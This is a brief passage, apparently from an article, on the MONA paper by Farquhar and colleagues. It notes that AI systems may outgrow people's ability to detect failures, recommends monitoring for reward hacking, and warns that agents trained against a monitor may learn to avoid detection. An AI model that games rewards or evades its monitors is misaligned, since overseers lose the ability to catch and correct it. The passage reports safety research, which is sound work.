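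Rohin Shah, first author of the broader paper, is also senior author of *MONA*, which gives a reason for this caution. Farquhar and colleagues write that reward modeling and assisted oversight both try to catch failures that people would otherwise miss, but they expect AI systems eventually to become too capable for people to detect such failures reliably. They present MONA as preparation for that stage and advise against training today's systems with it. For now, they recommend more monitoring for reward hacking, but warn that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection.
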